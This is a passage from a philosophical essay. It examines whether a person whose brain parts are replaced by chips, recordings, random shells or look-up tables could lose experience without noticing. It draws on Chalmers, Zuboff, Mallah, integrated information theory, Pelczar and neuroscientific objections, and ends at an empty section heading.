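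In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when the edges lost their colour. The experimenters adjusted the size of the coloured circle until each person detected the change about half the time, at an average radius of about 37.5 degrees. Attention helped a great deal, but people still missed some losses. The losses were brief, however, with the colour fading over four seconds, staying away for one and returning over the next two.

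People who do not notice that a street is grey are wrong about the street, but it is harder to say whether they are also wrong about their experience. They might never have experienced much colour at the edges of the scene, in which case they are wrong about their experience whenever they think the whole scene looks colourful. Their experience might have changed from coloured to grey without their noticing. Their brains might have supplied the missing colour, so that the edges still looked coloured to them and they were right about how things looked. Or they might have noticed the grey and forgotten it before anyone asked.

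Cohen and colleagues think it unlikely that people forgot such a large change immediately, and earlier experiments designed to separate forgetting from unawareness support this view. They accept that their own experiment may not distinguish the two. They also mention filling in as a possible reason why the world seems so colourful.

Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, gives a reason to doubt that experience is nearly colourless at the edges of vision. He modelled how human sensitivity to colour and contrast varies with distance from the centre of gaze, and applied the model to photographs of natural scenes. The colourfulness and sharpness available at the edges were not very different in kind from those at the centre. The model estimates what information is available, not what people experience, but it removes one argument for thinking that people must be wrong about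 what they experience at the edges.

Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues more generally that people do badly on many tests of visual awareness because the tests require complicated decisions, or details that peripheral vision does not preserve. Doing badly on them therefore doesn't prove that people's experience is poor. Her explanation doesn't fit the colour experiment perfectly, since everyone found the grey easy to see once they knew about it. But people absorbed in a rehearsal may have had little capacity left for judging anything else.

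Others think people really are mistaken about their own experience. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people do not have rich experience at the edges of vision, but believe they do because they find detail whenever they look for it. One experiment may support him. When people misjudged the tilt of a striped patch at the edge of vision, they were more confident if surrounding patches had made the tilt harder to judge. Beatson and colleagues object that the experiment did not compare the edge of vision with the centre. They suspect that overconfidence is only part of the explanation, and that the visual system also extends outwards what it finds at the centre.

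A small experiment by Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, tested whether memory supplies the missing colour. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Later, six saw part of a familiar scene before turning their heads towards the next part, while the other six saw plain grey first. When the new view had colour only in the middle, those who had seen part of the scene noticed this on 33% of trials, and those who had seen grey never did.

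If memory had filled in the missing colour, people with the familiar view should have been less likely to notice its absence. The result fits better with the idea that people use memory to predict what they will see, which makes the grey stand out. But the groups were tiny. If each person had one such trial, the groups differed by only two people. If those two would have noticed in either group, random assignment would have put both in the familiar-scene group about 23% of the time.

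Experiments on "change blindness" bear on Chalmers's switch, which is supposed to turn an apple from red to blue without anyone noticing. Beatson and colleagues describe studies in which people often missed large changes made to a picture during an eye movement, even though they had been told to look for changes. They were much more likely to notice a change to an object near where they were looking. A person who stares at an apple while its colour changes is in a much better position to notice, so these studies do little to make the unnoticed switching more believable.

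### Whether the patients' irrationality explains their mistakes

Chalmers sets blindness denial aside because the patients are not fully rational. Once the mechanisms for forming beliefs are impaired, he says, "anything goes". Such a patient might equally believe that he is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions and doesn't confabulate. Chalmers therefore claims only that a rational being with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms could not be so badly wrong about its experience.

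Anosognosia is usually selective, so a patient can be unaware of one deficit but aware of another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, a review of research on patients who are unaware of their paralysis, describes a study of 57 people with damage to the right hemisphere. Ten of them knew that one side of their body was weak but not that they were neglecting one side of space, and two showed the reverse pattern. Another patient, a 51-year-old woman, did not know for about a month that one side of her body was paralysed, but she realized almost immediately that she had gone blind. The review of metacognition also reports that anosognosia can leave other cognitive functions intact.

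These findings mostly concern paralysis and neglect, so they show only that a patient with Anton syndrome could be lucid about everything except her sight. Chalmers can accept that. He could say that her mechanisms for forming beliefs about her sight are impaired, however well she reasons about her family or her money. Unlike Joe, she responds badly to good evidence, as when she walks into a door and makes an excuse.

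The drawback of the narrower reply is that "impaired" now includes a fault confined to judgements about one's own experience, which is the fault Block finds in Joe. Block discusses the comparison with Anton syndrome in the same part of *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, which Mogensen cites when he raises the problem for Chalmers. Mogensen says that Anton patients have something like the profile of a Joe who has lost only his vision. Chalmers therefore has to explain why the possibility of Joe is much harder to accept than the existence of Anton syndrome.

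Chalmers might answer that doctors can find the Anton patient's impairment without knowing anything about her experience. They can see the damage on a brain scan and hear her describe a tie that nobody is wearing. Joe has no fault that they could detect in these ways. But this difference may also make Joe's mistake easier to understand. The Anton patient may need impaired reasoning to keep believing she can see when she bumps into furniture and other people contradict her. Joe faces no such evidence, so he could stay wrong without reasoning badly. The irrationality of Anton patients may therefore show only what it takes to keep that belief despite overwhelming evidence.

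Chalmers would presumably say that Joe's experience is evidence to the contrary. A man who holds up two red cards and sees only one is overlooking more direct evidence than a bruise. But defenders of partial zombies deny that a missing experience can serve as evidence unless it changes the signals that reach the parts of the brain that form beliefs. The two sides therefore disagree about how people know their own experience. Anton syndrome cannot settle this, because the strokes that blind the patient also change those signals.

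The other cases challenge Chalmers's claim about rational people more strongly. Many patients who have not discovered that they are half blind are lucid, and so were the people in the colour experiment. If some people in that experiment were wrong about how colourful their experience was, then rational people can be wrong about large parts of their experience.

Chalmers's claim allows for most of these cases, because it covers only people who are not distracted. The people in the headsets were attending to a rehearsal or a dance, and they saw the grey as soon as someone pointed it out. A patient who has not noticed a missing half-field can probably find it with a little help. The three drivers are harder to reconcile with the claim, but nobody reports what they said after a careful demonstration. The evidence therefore does not refute the claim that people are reliable about what they attend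 to, though it suggests that they are much less reliable about everything else.

This makes some of Joe's mistakes less surprising. He is attending to the players at the basketball game, and an ordinary spectator doing the same might also be wrong about how colourful the crowd looks at the edge of his vision. But if both turned to look at the crowd, the spectator would experience the colour he had assumed was there, while Joe would experience only a faint version of it and still not notice.

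None of the real cases combines all the features of a partial zombie:

| | Otherwise rational | Still mistaken when attending to what is missing | Performs normally there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton syndrome | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Undiscovered loss of half the field | Usually | Probably not | No |
| Healthy people who miss the grey edges | Yes | No | Only when they attend |
| Partial zombie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

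The last column shows the most important difference. An Anton patient who says that a card is red is guessing, whereas a partial zombie could pick out its exact shade from a chart. In the real cases, people who are wrong about their experience are also wrong about their surroundings, or lack information about part of them, which is how other people discover the mistake.

The evidence therefore weakens Zuboff's absurdity premise. The premise is appealing partly because it seems that nobody could lose half of their visual experience and sincerely say that it was all there, but the patient who denied losing the upper half of his field probably did. The evidence does less to weaken Chalmers's similar premise, that experience is very unlikely to fade while functioning stays the same, because in all of these cases functioning changed too, or people were not attending. The evidence has no bearing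 on whether the device would leave the man's behaviour unchanged, or on whether experience could vanish with the loss of a single neuron.

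## How much of a part's inner working must be copied

The man with the device goes on describing the right side of the room because the rest of his brain receives the correct signals. That explanation does not depend on what happens inside the device. If the explanation makes it absurd to suppose that he experiences nothing on the right side, the supposition should be equally absurd whatever sends the signals, even something nobody would expect to support experience.

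Suppose a surgeon takes out the man's left visual cortex for ten seconds while he looks at a red card. She could replace it with a copy that has a chip for each missing neuron, or with a differently wired device that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. She could play a recording, a fixed series of signals that fits what the man is about to see, or use a random source that sends the right signals by luck. Or she could install nothing and impose the right signals directly on the cut ends of the nerves.

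| In place of the left visual cortex | Right signals on this occasion | Right signals if the scene had been different | Same organization inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-by-neuron copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differently wired device | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recording | Yes | No | No |
| Random source | Yes, by luck | No | No |
| Nothing, with signals imposed at the cut | Yes | No | Nothing inside |

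A true replacement part has to send the right signals in other circumstances too, so the recording, the random source and the empty space don't qualify. The recording, for example, would have kept sending signals for red if the card had turned green. But the card didn't turn green, and for those ten seconds the rest of the man's brain does what it would have done with the tissue in place. If his experience were blank on the right side, he would be as badly wrong about it with a recording as with a perfect copy. Anyone who relies on the absurdity of partial zombies must either accept that he has normal experience in all five cases or explain why a partial zombie is absurd in some of them but not others.

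### Zuboff's random shells

Zuboff accepts the random source. He imagines replacing the visual cortex with a shell with energy moving randomly over its surface and flowing into the surrounding nerves. Nearly every trial would produce chaos. If only a thousand fibres left the shell, and each was equally likely to fire or not in each hundredth of a second, the chance of matching a normal visual cortex for one second would be one in 2^100,000. Zuboff thinks that if the signals did match, the person might not count as properly seeing anything, because his experience would have no reliable connection with the objects in front of him, but the experience itself would be the same as usual, since everything would seem the same to him.

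Zuboff holds that no mind remains when a shell replaces the whole brain rather than just the visual cortex. This shell sends random signals down the nerves to the muscles, and in one trial among countless others the body moves and talks exactly like a normal person. But since pretence can produce the same behaviour as sincerity, matching behaviour can't show that any particular state of mind is present. He treats the two shells differently because the visual cortex only serves the mental functions, whereas the rest of the brain includes them, so they survive the replacement of the visual cortex but not of the whole brain.

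A shell that replaces one hemisphere falls between these cases. Zuboff thinks the surviving hemisphere would experience the whole visual field, even with half of the visual cortex gone, because the shell would send it the right signals. But no function or experience would remain where the other hemisphere had been, and the surviving one would have the mistaken impression that everything was normal.

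This is a large concession, because it means that a person can lose half of his mental functions, and whatever experience went with them, while he speaks and acts as before and believes that nothing is missing. Zuboff can say that the surviving hemisphere is right about its own experience and wrong only about what exists elsewhere in the skull. Even so, the person's normal behaviour and sincere belief no longer guarantee that his experience is complete.

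He is less sure about a shell that neatly replaces a single function, such as some aspect of movement. He wonders whether this is "a bit of a shell game", then decides the shell could take part in the person's experience. He describes the readiness involved in seeing the Necker cube as a set of "tensions", and thinks it doesn't matter where they come from.

This fits badly with Zuboff's own theory. A viewer who sees the lower square as the front is ready to point to it or to keep her hand still, as she wishes. A random shell has no such readiness. It sends the right signal at the right moment, but would have been no more likely to send a different one if she had wanted something else. The shell in place of the visual cortex avoids this problem because the functions it feeds are intact and have their usual readiness. Zuboff would do better to say that a shell can't replace even one function.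 Otherwise, shells could take over movement, then speech, then imagination, and he would have to say at what point the mind had gone.

His distinction between serving a mental function and being one follows from his theory, so it isn't arbitrary, but it is less clear that brains divide that way. He counts imagination among the functions, and if picturing a tomato uses some of the same tissue as seeing one, the visual cortex belongs in both categories. The distinction also depends on the theory that the replacement argument was supposed to prove. Someone who thinks the visual cortex produces the look of things will agree that nothing mental goes on inside the whole-brain shell, and will say the same about the smaller shell.

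### Recordings, and Bishop's argument against computation

In 2002, Mark Bishop turned the gradual replacement argument against computational accounts of the mind. Jacques Mallah summarizes Bishop's argument in *The partial brain thought experiment*. Suppose surgeons have replaced a brain with a computer, which Chalmers would accept as conscious. They then replace the computer's components, one at a time, with dummies. Whatever signals it receives, each dummy goes through the same fixed series of states that the original component would have gone through on this occasion.

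For example, a component might send a signal only when it receives two signals at once. If it is about to receive two signals, then one, then two, its dummy will send a signal, then nothing, then a signal. The dummy would send the same sequence even if it received no signals.

The computer's actual activity stays the same as dummies replace more of its components. If experience can't plausibly fade or suddenly vanish when chips replace neurons, it seems that it can't do so here either. It should then survive even when every component is a dummy and the computer is only playing back a recording.

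This is a problem for computational accounts because they depend on counterfactuals, facts about what a system would have done with different inputs. A rock warming in the sun goes through a long series of physical states, and someone could label those states to match the steps of any computation. The usual reason for denying that the rock performs the computation is that it would not have gone through the right steps with a different input. But if a recording can be conscious, consciousness doesn't require that a system would have gone through the right steps with other inputs. Bishop concludes that a computational account then gives no basis for distinguishing a conscious computer from a rock.

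Chalmers replies that the dummies would gradually destroy the system's beliefs. His argument concerns a person who keeps their beliefs while their experience supposedly fades, so it doesn't apply to what he calls a "wind-up" system, which can carry out only one run.

Mallah sees two weaknesses in this reply. One is that opponents of functionalism can use it too, by saying that silicon chips also gradually destroy a person's beliefs while preserving everything he says and does. Chalmers can fairly answer that beliefs help explain what a person would do in other situations, and that Joe's chips support such an explanation but a recording does not.

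The other weakness is harder to repair. Surgeons could put dummies in the visual areas and leave alone the parts of the brain that form beliefs, as with the man who looks at a red card while a recording replaces his left visual cortex. He still reasons, remembers and speaks with ordinary tissue, which would respond differently to different signals. If he has no visual experience on his right, he is a partial zombie. A switch could alternate between the recording and the living tissue, and he would notice nothing. The principle of organizational invariance doesn't cover the recording, which lacks the functional organization of the tissue, but the intuition that Chalmers uses to support the principle applies to it just as well.

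### A brain with parts missing

Mallah thinks the dummies are a distraction, because they contribute nothing except the signals they send. In his own thought experiment, surgeons remove parts of a brain without replacing them, but the remaining tissue still receives the right signals at its edges and works as it would have in the whole brain. The surgeons then keep removing parts until no brain is left.

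People disagree about whether Robot, at the end of Chalmers's series, is conscious, but at the end of Mallah's series nothing is left that could be conscious, so nobody can say that experience continues unchanged throughout. Mallah also finds it implausible that experience would vanish all at once. He concludes that it diminishes gradually, and that the remaining tissue can't detect the loss because it receives its usual signals.

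He gives an example from mental arithmetic. A person with a whole brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and notes that she didn't need to carry the one. Suppose surgeons have removed whatever part of her brain deals with the units. The remaining brain adds the 2 and the 4, gets 6, and still has the thought that there was nothing to carry, because signals from the edge cause that thought. It believes it has added two-digit numbers, but it doesn't know that 3 and 5 make 8.

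Mallah says that if the surgeons remove the visual system and leave the parts that form beliefs, the partial brain will wrongly believe that it has visual experience. That brain is a partial zombie, so he accepts what Zuboff and Chalmers reject. He is a functionalist and has no doubt that a silicon brain can be conscious, but he thinks the fading argument doesn't support functionalism, because a belief about experience can remain after the experience is gone. His answer to Bishop is similar: as more dummies are added, the working part of the computer shrinks, and its consciousness becomes partial in the same way.

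Not quite everyone has to draw this conclusion from his series. Zuboff could say that a person with no visual system still has full visual experience as long as the right signals reach his mental functions. The person would start to lose experience only when the surgeons cut into the functions themselves, and he would then also lose the ability to form the beliefs that would have been false. This implies that a man could have perfect visual experience with an empty space at the back of his head, which is impossible if Victor Lamme is right that visual experience depends on signals passing back and forth within that region. Mogensen's holism does not easily solve this problem either, because he treats Joe's chips as part of a mostly neural pattern, and the empty space contains nothing that could be part of one.

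A functionalist might object that if a machine works out what signals the missing tissue would have sent, the machine is a replacement part and may supply the missing experience. Mallah's conclusion therefore needs signals that arrive by luck or from a source too simple to work them out. Getting the right signals by luck is extremely unlikely, but no less likely than the luck in the story of the shells.

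### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives a scientific reason to think that a part could send all the right signals without contributing any experience. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2004. Its supporters start with features they think every experience has, such as unity and definite limits, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them.

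Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that, under the current version of the theory, a system has integrated information if its present state carries information about its own past and future states that its parts would not carry separately. To measure this, a researcher considers ways of dividing the system and calculates how much information each division would destroy. The division that destroys the least determines the result, as Moon and Pae (2018) explain in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*. So if a system can be divided in some way without losing information, it has no integrated information as a whole.

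This quantity, written φₛ, sets the boundaries of conscious systems, because a region of matter is conscious only if its φₛ is higher than that of every other region overlapping it. A conscious region's "cause-effect structure", a detailed map of how its parts constrain one another's past and future states, determines what its experience is like. A second quantity, Φ, gives the overall amount of experience.

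According to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), this theory implies that a system without feedback cannot be conscious. In such a system, called feed-forward, signals travel in only one direction, so the later parts never affect the earlier ones.

Suppose that the man's device receives signals only from his eyes and sends signals only to the rest of his brain. Suppose also, with invented figures, that his whole brain had a φₛ of 10 before the operation and that the brain without its left visual cortex has a φₛ of 8. Before the operation, the whole brain had the highest value, so all of it was one conscious system. Afterwards, the brain and the device together have a value of zero, because nothing in the brain affects the device. The living tissue still has a value of 8, so it is now the conscious system, and the device is outside it.

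According to the theory, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, vision seems spread out in space because groups of adjoining neurons overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a visual scene. These neurons form a grid in which each is connected to its neighbours. If the surgeon removed the grid for the right side, the man has lost that part of his visual space. He still believes and says that he sees the whole room, so the theory implies that he is a partial zombie.

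The real case would be less simple, because the visual cortex also receives signals from the rest of the brain. A device that responded to those signals would form a loop with the living tissue, so the theory would not automatically exclude it. It would belong to the conscious system only if including it gave the highest φₛ. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch think an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small systems with little integrated information, because each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine.

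According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are, so this position is not a form of the biological view. It holds that consciousness depends on the physical connections, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that two functionally equivalent systems can differ in these. A neuron-by-neuron copy with the right physical connections could therefore preserve the man's experience, while a differently wired device could remove half of what he sees.

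The theory's claim about the device rests on a general rule about feedback, which the experiments cited for the theory do not test. Barrett and colleagues report that a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a more varied and widespread electrical response in conscious people than in people who are deeply asleep or anaesthetized. The theory predicts this, but its rivals arguably do too. Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it isn't well defined for one.

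Moon and Pae object that the theory makes the use of consciousness mysterious, since an unconscious system could do everything a conscious one does. Zuboff raises a similar difficulty when he asks how evolution could have organized qualia that made no difference to behaviour. Larissa Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, offers a possible defence of the theory. In computer simulations, simple agents with evolving neural networks developed more integrated information over the generations when they faced biological constraints and a sufficiently complex environment. Feed-forward networks need more components to do the same things as networks with feedback, so evolution may favour feedback, and experience may come with it.

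*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* raises a problem about self-knowledge. In its thought experiment, tiny machines secretly transfer the activity of Tononi's brain, including its connections, to an external computer. His integrated information falls until, according to his own theory, he becomes a zombie. Yet this "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists he is certain of his own consciousness. The original Tononi says the same things for reasons with the same causal form, and the amount of integrated information in his brain plays no part in those reasons. It is hard to see why the original should be entitled to his certainty if his twin is not.

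The paper then describes a hypothetical offer of $10,000 to Tononi to let someone torture him while his brain is in its digital form, with all memory of it erased before he returns to living tissue. If he believed the theory, he would expect to gain the money without suffering, but according to the paper, nobody would accept. A refusal might show only that he was not certain of the theory. The worry about self-knowledge is more serious, and it is worse for a partial zombie than for a twin with no experience. The theory starts from what people find when they reflect on their own experience, but it implies that a conscious, careful person could reflect on his and be wrong about half of it.

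### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, which relies on the fact that a feed-forward network can imitate one with feedback. For example, a light might come on when someone presses a button and stay on because its output feeds back to its input. A circuit without feedback can do the same job for three seconds. It passes each second's input along a line of delays and turns the light on if any input so far was a press. It needs more parts than the original, and each extra second requires still more, but nobody who saw only the button and the light could tell the two circuits apart.

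Applied to consciousness, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people say and do.
2. A feed-forward network could produce everything that a person with feedback in her brain says and does.
3. So no such test could show that consciousness requires feedback.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes the argument's target as any theory on which consciousness depends on a particular causal structure, regardless of its outward effects. Albantakis reports that other researchers have extended the argument to every kind of substitution. They argue that if replacing a conscious system's mechanisms could make it unconscious without changing its responses, those mechanisms can't be necessary to explain the evidence.

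Albantakis replies that this leaves out first-person experience. A healthy adult who says that she sees red can confirm it from her own experience, but an unfolded system that produces the same words cannot. She thinks researchers should first test a theory by how well it explains the experiences of healthy adults, and only then apply it to other systems. The theory does make unusual predictions about people. It implies that neurons can contribute to experience while they are silent, a prediction researchers are now testing, and that changing the brain's connections could alter experience even if its activity stayed the same.

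Her reply works best for a system that has no experience at all. The man with the feed-forward device is conscious, and he can attend to how things look as carefully as anyone. When he checks his report that the right-hand card looks red, he finds it correct. A defender of the theory has to say that his confirmation doesn't count because his brain is no longer normal. This is consistent, but it relies on the theory to decide whose first-person evidence to accept. However, the unfolding argument shows only that certain evidence could not separate two hypotheses, not that they are equally likely. If integrated information theory explained a great deal about ordinary experience, that would be some reason to believe what it implies about cases nobody could check.

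### Pelczar and the look-up table

The philosopher Michael Pelczar, by contrast, argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that only a brain's inputs and outputs matter to the mind it supports, and that the wiring between them could take any form.

Pelczar's test case is Blockhead, which Ned Block invented in 1981 and said had the intelligence of a toaster. In Pelczar's version, a computer replaces a person's brain and controls the body by radio. The computer runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment it turns the signals from the body's senses into a string of characters and finds that string in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The sheets are filled in so that, in any possible situation, the body would behave just as it would have with its own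 brain. Because the open sheet changes, the same input can produce a different response later, so Blockhead can learn.

Nobody could build it. Even if the senses had only two possible states and the computer checked them ten times a second, it would need about 2 × 10^90 sheets to cover every possible half-minute of input, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms.

Most functionalists think that Blockhead has no mind. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that its responses are nearly all fixed in advance, so its earlier states don't shape its later ones as a person's do. Pelczar answers that the open sheet does depend on everything that has happened so far. He then imagines a demon who writes down every response that Pelczar's own brain could make and uses the notebook to push the brain from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks he would still have all his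 usual beliefs. The example doesn't settle whether Blockhead has a mind, because Pelczar's brain would still go through its usual neural states, and Blockhead has nothing like them. Pelczar has a better answer to critics who say that searching a vast table is too inefficient to count as intelligence. Animals that use a lot of energy to keep warm still regulate their temperature, and Blockhead might likewise be thinking inefficiently.

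Pelczar argues that two brains with the same input-output properties have the same beliefs. His first reason is that beliefs are normally the direct causes of the behaviour we take as evidence of them, and the direct cause of that behaviour is the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. His second is that evolution shaped the brain's wiring mainly to produce that dependence. A critic can reply that beliefs may be the states that underlie the input-output properties, and Pelczar concedes that his two arguments leave room for this unless he can show that the inner wiring is irrelevant.

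Pelczar adapts Chalmers's switch to extend the view to experience. Blocky's brain is exactly like some ordinary person's, except that a workbook of spreadsheets does the job of his visual cortex. Flipping a switch replaces the workbook with the other person's visual cortex. Blocky then has an entirely natural brain, so he must have normal visual experience. But the switch doesn't change his brain's inputs and outputs, so on Pelczar's account it doesn't change his beliefs either. Blocky believes that his experience has not changed, and Pelczar holds that, under the laws of nature, a sane and sober person could not be wrong about such a dramatic change. It follows that Blocky had normal visual experience while using the workbook.

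If the argument works for silicon neurons, it also works for the spreadsheet. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals from either replacement, so a person who would have to notice the change with a faithful copy would almost certainly notice it with a spreadsheet too.

Pelczar adds that similar arguments apply to other kinds of experience, and concludes that Blockhead, which has no natural brain, would have the experience of an ordinary person. This step is much weaker. Almost everyone can agree that Blocky has beliefs about what he sees, because the parts of his brain that form them are intact. Once spreadsheets replace those parts, only Pelczar's account of belief guarantees that anyone is there to hold beliefs. People who think that Blockhead believes nothing can deny that it has experience without implying that anyone has a false belief.

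Zuboff would stop here too, since he thinks dispositions to behave never settle what state of mind someone is in. Pelczar puts more trust in dispositions, and points out that an atheist who plays a believer on stage would speak differently offstage.

Another case challenges Pelczar's trust in introspection. Suppose that a region of a woman's brain is in one state when she believes a claim and in another when she disbelieves it. A surgeon reverses the region's state and at the same moment alters its connections, so that nothing else in her brain changes. Pelczar says that her belief stays the same. If she concluded from introspection that it had changed, she would be wrong, because her introspection would still be tracking the region's state after that state had stopped indicating what she believes. Schwitzgebel gives much the same explanation of how a device could cause someone to misjudge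 her experience. Pelczar accepts that such errors about beliefs are possible but thinks that introspection of experience could not fail on this scale. He offers little argument for the difference beyond people's feeling of certainty.

His theory doesn't cover recordings or random shells, because it requires a brain's outputs to depend on its inputs in other circumstances too. But if a recording that happened to suit the scene replaced Blocky's workbook for a few seconds, Blocky would be just as sure that nothing had changed.

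### The grain that the absurdity supports

A partial zombie seems absurd because his beliefs about his experience conflict with the experience he has. A replaced part affects those beliefs only through the signals it sends to the parts of the brain that form them. For a region such as the left visual cortex, the absurdity therefore supports only the loosest possible standard of copying, that the right signals arrive at the right times, from any source or none. It gives no reason to require a chip for each neuron, or even a device that could have responded correctly to a different scene. If a recording supplies the signals, the man may fail to dodge a ball thrown at him. That is a reason to doubt that he sees the room, but not to doubt that the room looks normal to him.

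Zuboff can accept this standard because of his theory of what the visual cortex contributes. People who can't believe that a recording or an empty space would preserve the man's experience have to give up the claim that partial zombies are absurd, or at least stop treating it as decisive. They then have less reason to trust that claim when the replacement part is a silicon chip.

For the parts of the brain that form beliefs, the absurdity of a person being wrong about his own experience supports a standard for how much must be copied only together with an account of what it takes to have a belief. Functionalists generally agree that a neuron-by-neuron copy would keep a person's beliefs, so they can apply the argument to it, as Chalmers does. Few think a look-up table would keep them. If it would not, a person whose belief-forming regions were replaced by look-up tables could lose his experience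 without being wrong about it, because he would no longer have beliefs about it.

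## Whether a replacement part could be built and tested

The argument from replacement rests on the assumption that the device in the man's head affects the rest of his brain exactly as the missing tissue would have. Some philosophers doubt that anything except living tissue could do this. Their objection differs from Block's view that biology contributes something to experience apart from its function. As Pelczar explains, the philosopher Rosa Cao thinks consciousness requires biology only because nothing else can perform the same functions. If she is right, nobody could build the device.

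### What a neuron does besides firing

Each of Chalmers's chips detects the signals that reach a neuron, computes a result and produces the right output. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that brain cells do much more than this, because evolution has tied the brain's signalling to its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps its cells alive. For example, cells use the molecule ATP for energy, but neurons and the star-shaped cells that support them also use it as a signal. A chip that runs on electricity wouldn't need ATP for energy, but it would still have to release the right amounts at the right times to affect the neurons around it in the same way.

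Some signals don't travel along fixed connections. Nitric oxide, a gas that brain cells produce, spreads through the tissue and can affect cells with no direct link to its source. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, quotes Block as adding that neurotransmitters can drift slowly through the fluid between cells, and that many kinds of molecule can pass directly from one neuron to another through channels called gap junctions. Block says that such processes may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, though he sets the problem aside for the sake of argument. Neurons also influence one another through electric fields, an effect called ephaptic coupling. The forum post *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* argues that anyone who thinks an artificial neuron can ignore such effects has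 to show why.

Neurons depend on chemicals called growth factors. Cao notes that neurons in a laboratory dish develop unusual receptors because they encounter different growth factors than they would in the brain. A device that released the wrong ones might slowly change the living tissue beside it, even if its electrical signals were perfect. Neurons also change with use, so a chip that matched a neuron's responses at first would have to change in the same way to keep matching them.

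Many of these demands arise only where chips connect to living tissue. If chips have replaced every neuron, there are no living neurons left to nourish, and the chips can exchange digital messages instead of chemicals. In this respect, half a visual cortex may be harder to replace than a whole brain. This is awkward for the argument, because a partial zombie can arise only when just part of the brain has been replaced.

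Cao compares the problem to making a green brain. The brain's greyish-pink colour isn't one of its functions and is irrelevant to the mind, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate. She thinks a silicon duplicate faces similar obstacles, since simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

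But a chip wouldn't have to simulate every protein if only some of their effects mattered to the rest of the brain. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who points out that living systems keep working through constant small disturbances, much as a tornado keeps its shape while the air in it changes. The patterns that matter may therefore be coarser than the chemistry. Cao doubts that this is true of everything a brain does, but she is more optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions. Her argument makes a complete replacement for a brain region look very difficult, but doesn't prove that one is impossible.

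### How close a match has to be

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao's influence, thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense. Two systems can be more or less similar in what they do, but changing the material will always change something. One process will take a millisecond longer, or two processes that used to happen together will be slightly out of step. As surgeons replace more neurons, these differences will add up, and he sees no reason to assume that experience will stay the same.

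Chalmers has answered that an exact match isn't necessary. Neurons are noisy, so a neuron in the same situation might produce any of a range of outputs. If a chip's output falls within that range, the chip does as well as the neuron reliably could. Godfrey-Smith replies that this compares only single operations. Each output also affects how the neurons change, so small differences can compound over time.

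Timing matters especially to Godfrey-Smith because he suspects that experience depends partly on brain-wide electrical rhythms. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed fruit flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller one more attractive, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with the smaller object's flicker.

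In a rhythm of 25 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 40 milliseconds. A chip that delayed a signal by one millisecond would shift it by a fortieth of a cycle. If the signal passed through 20 such chips, it would arrive half a cycle late, so a signal due at a peak would arrive at a trough. A real brain might correct for some of the delay, but differences that seem negligible in one neuron could still matter in a large region.

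The fly experiment links the rhythm to attention but doesn't show that the rhythm produces experience. Godfrey-Smith calls his view a conjecture. He reports Block's objection that electric lights flicker all around us, so if these rhythms mattered a lot to consciousness, the flicker should have obvious effects on experience, and he doesn't claim to have an answer. He thinks an artificial system might be conscious without being alive, but its hardware would need electrical patterns like the brain's. A program that merely modelled those patterns on an ordinary computer would not be enough.

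### What the argument is worth without a perfect match

Chalmers replies to doubts about feasibility mainly by pointing out that his principle is conditional. If silicon can't reproduce the brain's functional organization, the principle implies nothing about silicon. Cao agrees that her case is compatible with the principle. Chalmers adds that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold for those systems and no others.

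This reply defends the principle but makes it less useful to a patient. To apply it to her own operation, she would need to know that the device matched her tissue closely enough, and the principle includes no standard for how close that is.

The argument still works if the replacement differs slightly from the original, though. Suppose the man's device sends every signal two milliseconds late. If the right side of his visual experience were blank, his mistake about the two red cards would be as hard to believe as with a perfect device. Godfrey-Smith is right that a slightly different process might produce a slightly different experience, but a two-millisecond delay doesn't explain how someone could lose half of his visual experience without noticing.

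Larger differences might explain the loss, but they would probably also change what the man believed and said. He would then complain about his sight, so he would not be a partial zombie. Godfrey-Smith's objection is therefore more damaging to conclusions about a whole brain. After billions of imperfect replacements, Robot might think and talk quite differently from Chalmers, and its experience could have changed along with its functioning. Nobody in the series would need to be badly wrong about his experience.

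### Whether missing experience would change behaviour

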